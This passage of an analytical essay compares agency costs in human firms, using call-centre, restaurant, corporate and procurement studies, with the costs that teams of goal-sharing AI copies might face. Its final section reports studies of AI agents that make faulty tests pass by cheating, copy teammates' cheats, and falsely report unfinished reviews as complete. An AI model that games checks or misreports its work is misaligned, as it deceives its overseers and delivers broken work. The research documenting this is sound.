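One group of 16 callers earned a flat $12 an hour, while another 16 worked in competing pairs in which the winner earned $16 an hour and the loser $8. Half of the callers on flat pay skipped at least one stranger and lied about it, compared with 15 of the 16 who competed. Ten of the competing callers left a skipped stranger to the next worker, compared with five on flat pay, but this is weaker evidence because a difference of that size could be due to chance.

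Simple self-interest predicts neither result exactly. Callers on flat pay had no money to gain from lying, though skipping calls that nearly always fail spares a person some tedium, and a few of the false entries may have been errors. Callers in competition could have done much more damage by crossing off past donors they had not reached, so that their rivals could not call them. But callers wrongly removed only 0.6% of the 3,301 past donors they had not dialed. They also didn't inflate the amounts they had raised, although this would have been easy.

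Flory and colleagues also tested whether higher pay would reduce cheating. They gave 32 callers the same competition but added a surprise $8 an hour to everyone's base pay. The share who cheated at least once fell to 69%. This was an expensive way to prevent lying, since average pay was two-thirds higher, at $20 an hour rather than $12. The extra pay may still have been worthwhile, because it also led callers to raise more money.

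The study counts how many people misbehaved at least once, but it doesn't estimate how much the charity lost. One evening's work is also weak evidence about employees who expect to see the same colleagues for years. Still, AI copies that were judged against one another and wanted the top rank would have the same motive to misbehave as the callers, and they might not share the callers' scruples.

### Theft in restaurants

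Waiters can steal, for example, by taking a customer's cash and then canceling the sale, or by moving a drink that one table has paid for onto another table's bill. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants, from five chains, that installed software to detect such theft. Each week the software sent managers a report of cases so blatant that the waiter could have no defense. Installation dates depended on the vendor's travel schedule, not on where theft was worst, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it.

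According to a 2013 draft by Pierce and colleagues, the theft the software could identify averaged $108 a week per restaurant and fell by $24, or 22%. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Drink sales rose by $927.

These are large sums for an industry with profits of about 3.5% of revenue. If $2,975 is 7% of a restaurant's weekly revenue, the restaurant takes in about $42,500 a week and, at the average margin, makes a profit of about $1,500. Drinks have margins of 60% to 90%, so the extra drink sales alone would be worth $560 to $830.

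Most of the improvement came from existing waiters changing their behavior. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave afterwards, apparently by choice, since few left soon after being named in a report. But sales by those who stayed rose by about $2 an hour.

It is less clear what the waiters changed. They may have sold more food and drink to replace their lost income with tips, and average tips rose slightly, from 14.8% of the bill to about 15.1%. They may have worked harder because they felt watched in general. Or they may have stopped a lot of theft that the software couldn't detect.

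The restaurant's owner gains in each case, but the economy may not. When a waiter pockets the money for a $6 beer, the customer still gets the beer and the waiter gains what the owner loses, so total output is the same. When a waiter ignores a customer who wanted another beer, nobody gets the $6 or the beer. Both are agency costs to the owner and would limit how far the restaurant could grow, but only the missed sale reduces production. If the 7% was mostly hidden theft, it is much weaker evidence of how productive an organization of loyal waiters would be.

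### Losses that firms have already prevented

Researchers can observe only the misconduct that remains after a firm has tried to prevent it. In the shop with the yearly stock count, a perfectly loyal manager would save the owner $16,000 a year. A researcher who persuaded the owner to add a second count would see losses fall by $2,000, and one who secretly canceled the yearly count would see them rise by $21,000. The restaurant study resembles adding a count and the call-center experiment resembles canceling one, so neither measures the whole agency cost, even if the researchers make no mistakes.

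Firms can spend a great deal on preventing misconduct. Flory and colleagues mention that JPMorgan spent $730 million and hired 2,500 compliance workers to improve its operations through surveillance of its employees. An estimate based only on observed theft or fraud would leave out this spending, though the bank would need some of it even if every banker were loyal.

Firms also protect themselves by giving up some profit. An employer who knows that competition makes callers cheat may pay a flat wage and accept fewer pledges. An owner who can't find a manager she trusts may never open a second shop, and the profit it would have made isn't recorded anywhere. All of these studies measure losses inside existing firms, at the size their owners chose. If agency costs are what keeps firms from growing, as Dai argues, the most important loss is in the larger firms that were never built, which a field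 experiment in a restaurant can't detect.

These omissions make the studies understate agency costs, but the choice of firms often makes them overstate those costs, because researchers and software vendors work with firms where theft and idleness are serious enough to be worth measuring. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Owners who manage their own firms

In human firms, owners and top managers come closest to sharing a goal when the manager owns the whole firm, because that manager bears the full cost of every wasted dollar. Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, used these firms as a baseline for 1,708 small American corporations. Agency costs, judged by the firms' spending and sales, were higher when an outsider ran the firm. They fell as the manager's ownership share grew and rose with the number of shareholders who were not managers.

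In *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms*, Gogineni, Linn and Yadav (2022) repeated the comparison with data on more than 42,000 British firms from 2004 to 2010. They called a firm owner-managed if its managers owned at least 99% of it, and matched each such firm with others of similar size in the same industry.

| Measure | British firms run by their owners | Other private British firms | Difference | Difference in the American sample |
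|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per pound of assets | 2.20 | 2.07 | 6% lower | 9% lower |
| Operating expenses per pound of sales | 0.37 | 0.41 | 9% higher | 11% higher |
| Earnings per pound of assets | 0.119 | 0.104 | 13% lower | Not examined |

The 13% gap in earnings reflects conflicts among shareholders as well as disloyal managers, because many firms with outside managers also have several shareholders. For example, the owner of 60% of a company can make it rent his building at twice the market price, so that the other shareholders pay part of his gain. Gogineni and colleagues separated the two problems and found that unequal ownership raised operating expenses about four times as much as separating ownership from management did, and cut earnings about twice as much. Loyal staff, whether human or AI, would not resolve conflicts among the owners they serve.

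The firms may also differ in ways unrelated to agency. An owner who manages the firm can take income as dividends instead of salary, which lowers recorded expenses without saving anything. A fast-growing firm may spend more relative to its sales and also need a professional manager. Gogineni and colleagues tried to address such problems by predicting each firm's type of management from the share of outside-managed firms in its area and industry, and the gap remained. This method works only if area and industry don't affect performance in other ways that the analysis missed. For example, a district with many professionally managed firms may also have higher rents and wages, which would raise expenses.

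The comparison can also underestimate agency costs, because employees of owner-managed firms may shirk as much as those of other firms. If both kinds of firm lose a tenth of their output to idle staff, the comparison shows none of that loss.

Gogineni and colleagues roughly estimated that, across the British economy, agency problems added operating expenses equal to 5.6% of GDP and reduced firms' earnings by 3.2% of GDP. This is the closest available estimate to a national total. The two figures should not be added together, because higher expenses reduce earnings. Earnings may have fallen by less than expenses rose because some of the extra spending brought in money.

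Private firms account for about 2 of the 5.6 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from firms with both outside managers and unequal shareholders. Private firms in which the only conflict was between owners and managers had extra expenses of about 0.1% of GDP. Most of the total therefore comes from publicly traded companies, whose average assets were 28 times those of the private firms. Very few owner-run firms are that large, so the largest part of the estimate depends on the comparison with the least evidence. Some of the extra expense, such as inflated executive salaries, is a transfer from shareholders to managers.

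### Perks, entrenchment and capital budgets

For large public companies, economists have also tried modeling a manager with some degree of self-interest. They find the degree that best reproduces how real companies behave, then calculate what the companies would be worth without that self-interest. The estimate depends on the model, and each model covers only a few of the ways managers can serve themselves.

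Boris Nikolov and Toni Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, applied the method to companies' cash reserves. In their model, the manager owns only part of the firm, earns more if the firm is bigger, and can spend some of its money on perks. They found that perks had the largest effect on cash reserves, pay based on firm size had a smaller effect, and agency problems had little effect in small firms.

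Two studies estimate the loss to shareholders. Interest payments reduce a company's taxes, yet many companies borrow less than this would seem to justify. A manager who diverts some of the company's cash has a reason to avoid debt, because lenders have the first claim on that cash. *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics* (Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff, 2012) found that agency costs averaging 1.5% of the value of a company's shares would be enough to explain the low borrowing. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) found that boards act as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million, mostly because chief executives are entrenched rather than because replacing them is that expensive. Taylor estimated that shareholders' wealth would be 3% higher without this reluctance to fire chief executives.

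These losses are much smaller than the 13% gap in British earnings, although they are measured as a percentage of share value rather than of yearly earnings. They are the losses that remain despite boards, auditors, large shareholders and the threat of takeover. The full agency cost of top management would also include what companies spend on all of these.

Politics below the chief executive may send money to the wrong divisions. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (2013), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that division heads at S&P 500 companies received more capital for their divisions if they had social connections with the chief executive. These connections mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board.

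In companies with weak governance, budgets that followed connections were the kind of favoritism Milgrom and Roberts described, and they made investment less efficient and reduced the value of the firm. But in companies where head office had particular difficulty knowing what its divisions were doing, connections made investment more efficient. A chief executive may learn more from a division head she knows well, or be better able to judge what he tells her. So a budget that follows friendships is not entirely wasteful, because friendship can partly serve the purpose that a shared goal would serve among copies.

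### Self-serving and merely careless officials

Some government offices pay far more than others for the same ordinary goods, such as paper and desks. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti (2009) asked how much of this waste is active, meaning the official gains from it, as with a bribe or a favor to a friend's company, and how much is passive, meaning the official gains nothing.

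To tell the two apart, they looked at an Italian agency that negotiated national contracts for common goods. Public bodies could buy through these contracts or on their own. An official who takes bribes from a supplier has a reason to avoid the national contract, since it leaves nothing to negotiate, while one who is just bad at finding low prices has good reason to use it. If the offices that pay the most on their own are also quick to use the national contract, corruption is probably not the main cause of their high prices.

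On this test, Bandiera and colleagues estimated that 83% of the waste was passive and 17% was active. Central government bodies paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods.

A purchasing office staffed by copies with a shared goal might save more than 17% of the waste, because some passive waste is also an agency cost. Passive waste covers officials who don't know how to find a better price, officials tied down by rules, and officials who could have found a better price but had no reason to look. The last group is shirking, like the shop manager who closes at six. If a third of the passive waste came from such people, agency costs would make up 45% of the total. Some of the rules may also exist only because legislators feared corruption, so loyal purchasers could work without them.

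The Italian data don't show how much of the 83% came from officials who didn't know how to buy well and how much came from officials who didn't make the effort. A copy that cared about the public's interests would make the effort, but it might still not know how to buy well.

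## Which costs remain when everyone wants the same thing?

Coordination costs remain, and team theory gives a way to calculate them. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), as quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011), defines a team as an organization whose members have only common interests. Radner (2018) adds common beliefs to the definition, so members who saw the same facts would draw the same conclusions.

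Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, started with the case where everyone wants the same thing because it is simple. Groves doubted that this case fits large human organizations, but it fits AI copies with a shared goal much better. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, asked readers to imagine an engineer programming a set of computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, to run many production units for the greatest total output. They set aside what would make a manager follow the program.

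### Two branches and one umbrella

Suppose the harbor branch and the hill branch sell the same umbrella. Let *t*₁ be the price that would suit the harbor's customers and *t*₂ the price that would suit the hill's, both in dollars above or below the chain's usual price. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each branch knows only its own. The branches then choose their actual prices, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The chain loses money when a price doesn't suit local customers, and also when the two prices differ, because customers who notice feel cheated. The total loss is

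(*a*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *t*₂)² + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

Selfish branches ignore the last term and charge exactly what suits their own customers. The gap between their prices costs the chain 2 on average.

Copies with the shared goal would adjust their prices less. The harbor copy doesn't know the hill's price but expects it to be 0 on average, so its own best price is *t*₁/2. The hill copy does the same, and the average loss falls to 1. If the copies can tell each other what they know, each gives twice as much weight to its own customers as to the other's, and the loss falls to 2/3.

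| Branches | Harbor's price | Hill's price | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, ignoring the mismatch | *t*₁ | *t*₂ | 2 |
| Selfish, but each bears half the mismatch | 2*t*₁/3 | 2*t*₂/3 | 10/9 |
| Shared goal, no messages | *t*₁/2 | *t*₂/2 | 1 |
| Shared goal, full communication | (2*t*₁ + *t*₂)/3 | (*t*₁ + 2*t*₂)/3 | 2/3 |

Conflict therefore costs 1 and missing information costs 1/3. No organization could avoid the remaining 2/3, because prices cannot both match each other and suit two different sets of customers. Missing information causes the largest loss when both branches need the same change. If each should charge a dollar more, copies that cannot communicate add only 50 cents each, although their prices would still match if both added the full dollar.

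The ratio of three to one depends on how much matching matters. If the last term has weight *m*, the loss from conflict is 1 + 2*m* times the loss from missing information. The ratio is 1.2 when *m* is 0.1 and 21 when *m* is 10.

The loss from conflict also depends on how selfish the branches are. In the second row of the table, each branch bears half the loss from the mismatch and so takes some account of it. The loss from conflict is then only 1/9, a third of the loss from missing information, which fits Hanson's warning that matching values might improve coordination only a little. Most division heads in real firms probably fall between the first two rows.

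### How much a team has to say

A team can often do well with very few messages. In Groves and Radner's model, a resource manager divides a limited supply among many enterprises, as a head office might divide a shipment of coats among its branches. Each branch also makes a local decision that should fit its share, such as how much shelf space to clear. The head office sends every branch one number, which works like a price, and each branch replies with the quantity it would want at that price.

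This exchange does as well as one in which every branch sends head office a full report. Only complete communication, in which every branch also knows every other branch's circumstances, does better, and its advantage shrinks as the chain grows. If the local decision depends fairly strongly on the shipment (*q*² = 1/2 in their notation, where the limit is 1), their formulas imply that the exchange captures at least 67% of the value of complete communication with two branches, 91% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

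The messages resemble those in a market, but the branches should not each maximize profit as independent firms would. Groves and Radner found that no single price for all branches would make this produce the best local decisions. Copies with the shared goal could follow the best decision rules directly. Groves showed that selfish managers would follow them too, but only under a more complicated scheme in which the price depends on the quantity delivered.

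These results assume that losses grow with the square of an error, which makes the problem easier to solve. Finding the best rules is much harder in general. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. More intelligent members would not change that, though a good approximation is often enough.

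### Conventions and codes

Sometimes several arrangements are equally good and the members only have to settle on the same one. Suppose a thousand copies face a thousand equally urgent tasks, with no rule for dividing them. If each copy picks at random, about 37% of the tasks go unclaimed. If the copies all reason alike from the same information, they may all pick the same task. Numbering the copies solves the problem with almost no effort, and so does the file lock in Anthropic's software for teams.

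Nobody can write such a rule for an unforeseen situation. Garicano and Rayo describe the economist David Kreps's view that a company's culture fills this gap with a simple principle that everyone expects everyone else to follow. People may keep following the principle even when they can all see that it is inefficient in a particular case. AI copies with the same training might guess each other's choices more easily than strangers would, and a developer could give all of them a new convention overnight.

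People resist new conventions partly out of self-interest. Hewlett-Packard had long offered its staff autonomy and a job for life, and struggled to change this when it moved into personal computers. Its employees could not tell whether the new culture was necessary or whether management was just breaking a promise. Copies with a shared goal would not have this suspicion, so this source of resistance would disappear.

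Teams also need codes, because full explanations take time. Garicano and Rayo's model shows that even a very crude code can achieve most of what full information would. Suppose each of two branches can run its own sale, worth anything from nothing to $3,000, or the two can run a joint sale worth $3,000 in total. Each branch knows only what its own sale would be worth. Without communicating, they earn $3,000 on average, and with full information they would earn $3,500. If each says only "low" (below $2,000) or "high", and they hold the joint sale when both say "low", they earn about $3,444. That is a gain of $444, almost nine-tenths of the $500 they would gain from full information.

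Suppose the harbor branch takes the hill branch's "high" to mean "low" and "low" to mean "high". Each branch still turns up for the joint sale on some days, but never on the same day as the other. If a branch that turns up alone earns nothing, average earnings fall to about $2,333, less than the branches would earn without communicating.

Such misunderstandings have killed people on the same side. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over a no-fly zone in Iraq, though the fighter pilots had no wish to harm the people on board. The two services used the same terms for different areas, so the pilots did not expect to find helicopters there. The helicopters also sent the wrong response to an electronic query because the services did not share identification codes.

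Copies of one model start with a common language, but they could still develop different terms, as the Army and the Air Force did. A group of copies that had worked on the harbor accounts for months could fill its notes with abbreviations that other copies misread. Human engineers prevent this by agreeing on definitions in advance. For example, the companies that built the B-2 bomber wrote a common system of part definitions and modeling rules, which let their designers work on the plane together. Copies would probably need to do the same for any large project.

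### Expertise and attention

A firm staffed by perfectly loyal people would still have managers. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains hierarchy by the cost of acquiring knowledge. Workers learn to solve the most common problems, and specialists learn the rare ones and help when a worker is stuck.

Garicano and Rayo use a simple version of this model to show how much is lost when the wrong person has the specialist's job. Suppose every branch faces one problem a day. Nine in ten problems are easy and worth $100 if solved. The rest are worth $500, but only an expert can solve them. Advising a branch takes the expert a tenth of a day, so she can serve 100 branches, ten of which will call on an average day. Together, she and the branches produce $14,000 a day. If she swaps places with an ordinary branch manager, the total falls to $9,050, even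 though everyone is as loyal as before.

Identical copies would avoid this mistake, since the copy giving advice is exactly as able as the one in the branch. Like most of the gains in Patel's essay, this advantage comes from copying skill and would not require a shared goal. Some hierarchy could return to save money, with a cheap model handling easy problems and passing the rest to an expensive one.

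It can be hard to tell whether an organization chose the wrong manager out of ignorance or self-interest. Garicano and Rayo's main example is the Spanish savings banks, or *cajas*, many of which failed in the financial crisis. Banks whose chairmen had neither graduate education nor relevant experience had around 40% more bad loans than those whose chairmen had both. Garicano and Rayo classify this as a failure that did not involve conflicting incentives. But the chairmen were political appointees, and if politicians gave out the posts as favors, the bad loans were partly an agency cost.

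Attention is limited as well, which may be why Shah found his company's plan too complex to grasp. In 2025, the largest AI models could take in up to about 2,000 pages at once. If each of a thousand branches wrote ten pages a day, the copy at head office would have 10,000 pages a day to read. It could rely on summaries by other copies, which would leave things out, or let the branches decide more for themselves.

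Adding copies does not necessarily help, because a firm with a fixed computing budget has to divide it among them, as a reader of Patel's essay pointed out. Ten copies on a project each get a tenth of the tokens, and they use some of those to tell each other what they have done. The work finishes sooner, but one copy is usually the better choice unless speed matters or the task is too big for a single context.

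### Knowledge on the spot

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy needs, because so much of it concerns particular times and places. One person knows which trucks are traveling half empty today, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Gathering this knowledge would be a problem even if everyone were eager to tell the planner the truth.

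In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect that AI able to do all the mental work people do will favor central control, because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and let one decision-maker process far more of it. Mrs. Fields Cookies moved this way in the 1980s, when a computer system at its headquarters told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

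Their model compares a head office that owns all the branches with managers who each own one. Let *N* be the number of branches and *K* the number head office can keep track of. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's efforts by *λ*, and a manager acting alone can realize a share *α* of their uncoordinated value. Central ownership is sure to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + *α* · (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

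Suppose there are 1,000 branches and *α* is 0.2. If head office can keep track of all of them, coordination has to raise the value of managers' efforts by about 20%. If it can keep track of only half, the required increase is about 140%.

Part of this trade-off concerns incentives rather than knowledge. In the model, a manager who owns the shop has more reason to learn about its customers, because the manager can keep some of the benefit even if negotiations with head office fail. A copy with the shared goal would learn about them without owning the shop, so the model understates how far an organization of such copies could centralize without weakening its members' efforts.

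A copy can also pass on what it knows more easily than Hayek's shopkeeper could, because it can send its entire context to head office word for word. But the context holds only what the copy has read or recorded, and head office still has to find time to read it. Knowledge of rare cases may not be in any record, and some knowledge depends on touching or seeing things.

Even if AI systems made every decision, some control would stay local because information takes time to travel. A trading program close to the exchange can react before a distant one receives the news, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

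### Checking for mistakes

An auditor who suspects theft arrives unannounced and doesn't rely on the manager's own list of problems. The firm may also forbid the person who orders goods from paying for them. Catching honest mistakes requires none of this, and a worker who shares the firm's goal will help the auditor look for them.

Suppose a copy processes 1,000 invoices a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $50. Checking an invoice costs 50 cents and catches 80% of errors, so checking all of them costs $500 and saves $800. But the copy could mark the 100 invoices it is least sure about. If these contain 70% of the errors, checking only those costs $50 and saves $560, which raises the net gain from $300 to $510. A dishonest manager would leave the suspicious invoices unmarked, so the firm would have to check them all. The extra gain depends on the copy being able to tell when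 it is likely to be wrong, and sharing a goal doesn't give it that ability.

Copies may be poor at checking one another. If two workers each get 2% of invoices wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.04% of invoices. But identical weights can give copies the same blind spots. If half of each copy's errors come from shared blind spots, both will be wrong on just over 1% of invoices, roughly 25 times as many. So an organization of copies would have reason to pay for other kinds of checks, such as automatic tests, a different model or a human reviewer.

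The same weakness affects approvals. Garicano and Rayo cite work by Sah and Stiglitz showing that centralized decisions let through fewer failures but also fewer good ideas. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Requiring two independent approvals cuts these figures to 81% and 4%. A second copy that read the same file would mostly repeat the first one's judgment, so requiring its approval would lower both figures only slightly.

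Checks for error can be very valuable even among people who broadly want the same result. Garicano and Rayo mention a five-point checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care that cut bloodstream infections by 82%, even though doctors and nurses already wanted to avoid infecting their patients.

Like the shop's stock count, data recorders in trucks helped with both supervision and planning. They showed employers how fast and how carefully drivers drove, and helped dispatchers match loads with vehicles.

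### Missing motives and missing know-how

Garicano and Rayo attribute about seven of the ten largest American bankruptcies from 1980 to 2014 to divergent interests. Four financial companies took risks for short-term rewards, two companies grew for the sake of growing, and Enron's managers committed crimes. Of the other three, Energy Future Holdings made a mistaken bet on natural gas prices with borrowed money, and General Motors and Chrysler had a mixture of problems, including incompatible internal codes. The seven cases support Dai's emphasis on differences in what people want, although Garicano and Rayo warn that the sample contains too many banks and empire builders. Bankruptcies are also weak evidence about everyday waste.

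Better evidence on everyday waste comes from *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai that had 28 plants between them. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that, on average, 19% of a plant's workers checked for defects and mended them. Consultants examined every plant, then spent four months helping 11 randomly chosen firms adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects daily and keeping the factory floor tidy. Defects fell by about half at these firms, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant.

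They concluded that the firms had passed up these profits mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures. They knew that other firms measured defects but didn't believe doing so would be profitable. J-PAL calls the evidence for this explanation speculative. If this explanation is right, owners who wanted higher profits were losing almost as large a share of output because of ignorance as Safelite lost by paying its installers hourly wages.

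Know-how accounts for only part of the 17% gain, because the new practices included bonuses, which improved efficiency and attendance. Blattman's *Evidence of $100 bills lying on (Indian) sidewalks* gives agency costs a larger role. In this reading, Indian courts make it impractical to enforce honest conduct, so owners trust only their families and cannot run more plants than they have male relatives to manage. The most efficient firm in the study had a single plant because its owner had no sons or brothers. On this view, the daily records mattered mostly because they let owners monitor their employees and so delegate more. The consulted firms did open more plants than the others over the next three years. The plants that owners don't build because they lack trust are an agency cost, and managers with a shared goal would remove it.

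*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), an experiment with soccer-ball makers in Pakistan, found a clearer case of workers' incentives blocking a useful technology. Employees received about a month's earnings if they showed the owner that they could use it. The payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption. AI copies with a shared goal would have shown the owner without being paid.

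Firms can also lose know-how they have acquired. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment in the Indian firms, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Firms often said this was because managers had left or directors lacked time. Many practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms. An organization of copies could keep a departing manager's knowledge by saving the manager's context, and could give every plant the same instructions at once. It would still need to notice when those instructions no longer suited a particular plant.

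## What have teams of AI agents shown so far?

Teams of AI agents have cheated on tests, avoided difficult tasks, reported work they had not done and approved work they had identified as faulty. An owner would suspect employees who did these things of putting their own interests first, but AI copies might do them for other reasons.

Suppose the harbor copy reports a full stock count after counting only half the stock. It may be trying to get a better rating than the hill copy, which is a conflict of interest between copies. It may have learned in training that reports of finished work score well, in which case every copy has the same disposition. Or it may have no information about the branch's second storeroom.

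The remedy depends on the cause. Rauba and colleagues recommend tools, such as payment by results, that economists designed for people with private interests. These would not help a copy that had never heard of the storeroom. The table shows how a change in the team's circumstances should affect each cause.

| Change | Conflict between copies | Disposition all copies share | Lack of skill or information |
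|---|---|---|---|
| One copy works alone | Behavior stops | Behavior continues | Usually continues |
| Private payoffs change | Behavior changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Copies get better information or tools | Little effect | Little effect | Behavior improves |
| Another model does the same job | Continues if the new model also follows its payoffs | Often changes | Improves if the new model is more capable |

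### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, 17 in total with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. The first 14 used only copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told any agent that could not finish to stop and explain why. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

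When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16. Each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents who saw a cheating submission labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

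Teammates explain only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. The same change raised the rate for an older model, GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%.

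A conflict of interest between copies explains little of this. The cheating agents took nothing from their teammates but hurt whoever wanted working code, and Vaid never rewarded one agent at another's expense.

Vaid considers two other reasons for the copying. Agents may have taken the label "accepted" as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so after Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat also showed agents a method when every honest solution had failed. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

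Better information helped some models more than others. When Vaid added a note telling agents that the test was wrong, GPT-4.1's rate of copying fell from 86% to 44%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. So mistaking the faulty test for a real requirement does not explain most of Luna's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same instructions and could see an accepted cheat, but it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that the models differ in disposition.

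The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the overall rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the test. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

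Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem, even when that problem's file was empty. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first copy's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The bad example had changed the copies' contexts, not their weights, so an employer like Shulman's, who often restarts workers from a saved state, would remove most of its effect.

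In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for passing a checker that code could fool. The small models learned to cheat, and the researchers then showed their code to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Claude models are therefore not always more honest than others, although a low rate can also reflect a lack of skill, because an agent has to understand the trick to use it.

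That cheater was a trained version of the openly available model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Versions without that training copied its cheating in at most 0.6% of submissions, so a common origin did not make them cheat too. But Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each clean copy of a model learned from the previous copy's passing code. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the code also came with more frequent and more persuasive justifications for the trick.

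### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent that skips part of a job and says nothing resembles the Chicago callers who invented results for numbers they had not dialed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models long but feasible reviews, such as a security audit or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

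Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

Rivalry between copies is unlikely to have caused the incomplete reviews, because many of these agents worked alone. The tasks were not too large either, since all the files fit in each model's context. The models differed in how often they disclosed that a review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 did so in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59.

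In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told agents either to delegate much of the review to subagents or to do it all themselves. Agents that had to delegate covered more files, but the reports on a large majority of incomplete reviews were still misleading. A likely cause is training that rewards the appearance of success, a problem that arises in any job that is hard to measure.

Silent failure of this kind is also common elsewhere. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tasks in simulated personal apps, where the apps' data show whether the agent did the job. Among systems that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures involved a false announcement. These were more common on easier tasks, where agents stopped after a brief look, which suggests carelessness more than inability.

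Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it studied (235) overstated what the work had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent said the work was complete when requirements were unfinished. In another 56, it inferred too much from a partial check. One agent, for example, ran a test that did not use a program's actual services and then wrote that the program should start normally, a mistake a human engineer could make in good faith.

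A team can also stop too early even when no agent is shirking. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divides the information needed for an answer among many agents, which have to ask one another for it. Premature answers were the most common failure, at 37.2%. In one case, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. But successful teams took fewer rounds than unsuccessful ones, and agents checked their work in over 95% of both successful and unsuccessful runs. *Silo-Bench* concludes that the agents made enough effort but had trouble knowing what information they still needed.

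### Hard tasks that nobody takes

The best-known report of agents avoiding hard work comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early design in which agents of equal rank chose their own tasks through a shared file. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. Lin does not say how many tasks the agents avoided or whether they all ran on one model.

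Agents forgot to release their locks on the shared file, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. The agents also preferred small changes, a pattern that free riding would produce if each left the hard part to the others. But they had no free time to gain by shirking, and a large change carried a real risk of conflicting with another agent's, so an agent that cared only about the project might also have preferred small changes.

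Cursor solved most of the problem by separating planners, who create tasks, from workers, who each finish one task. Agents in the new design ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Clear responsibility can also reduce free riding among people, because it shows who failed to do the job. But Cursor's agents improved without bonuses or penalties, so the original problem looks more like poor coordination than a conflict of interest.

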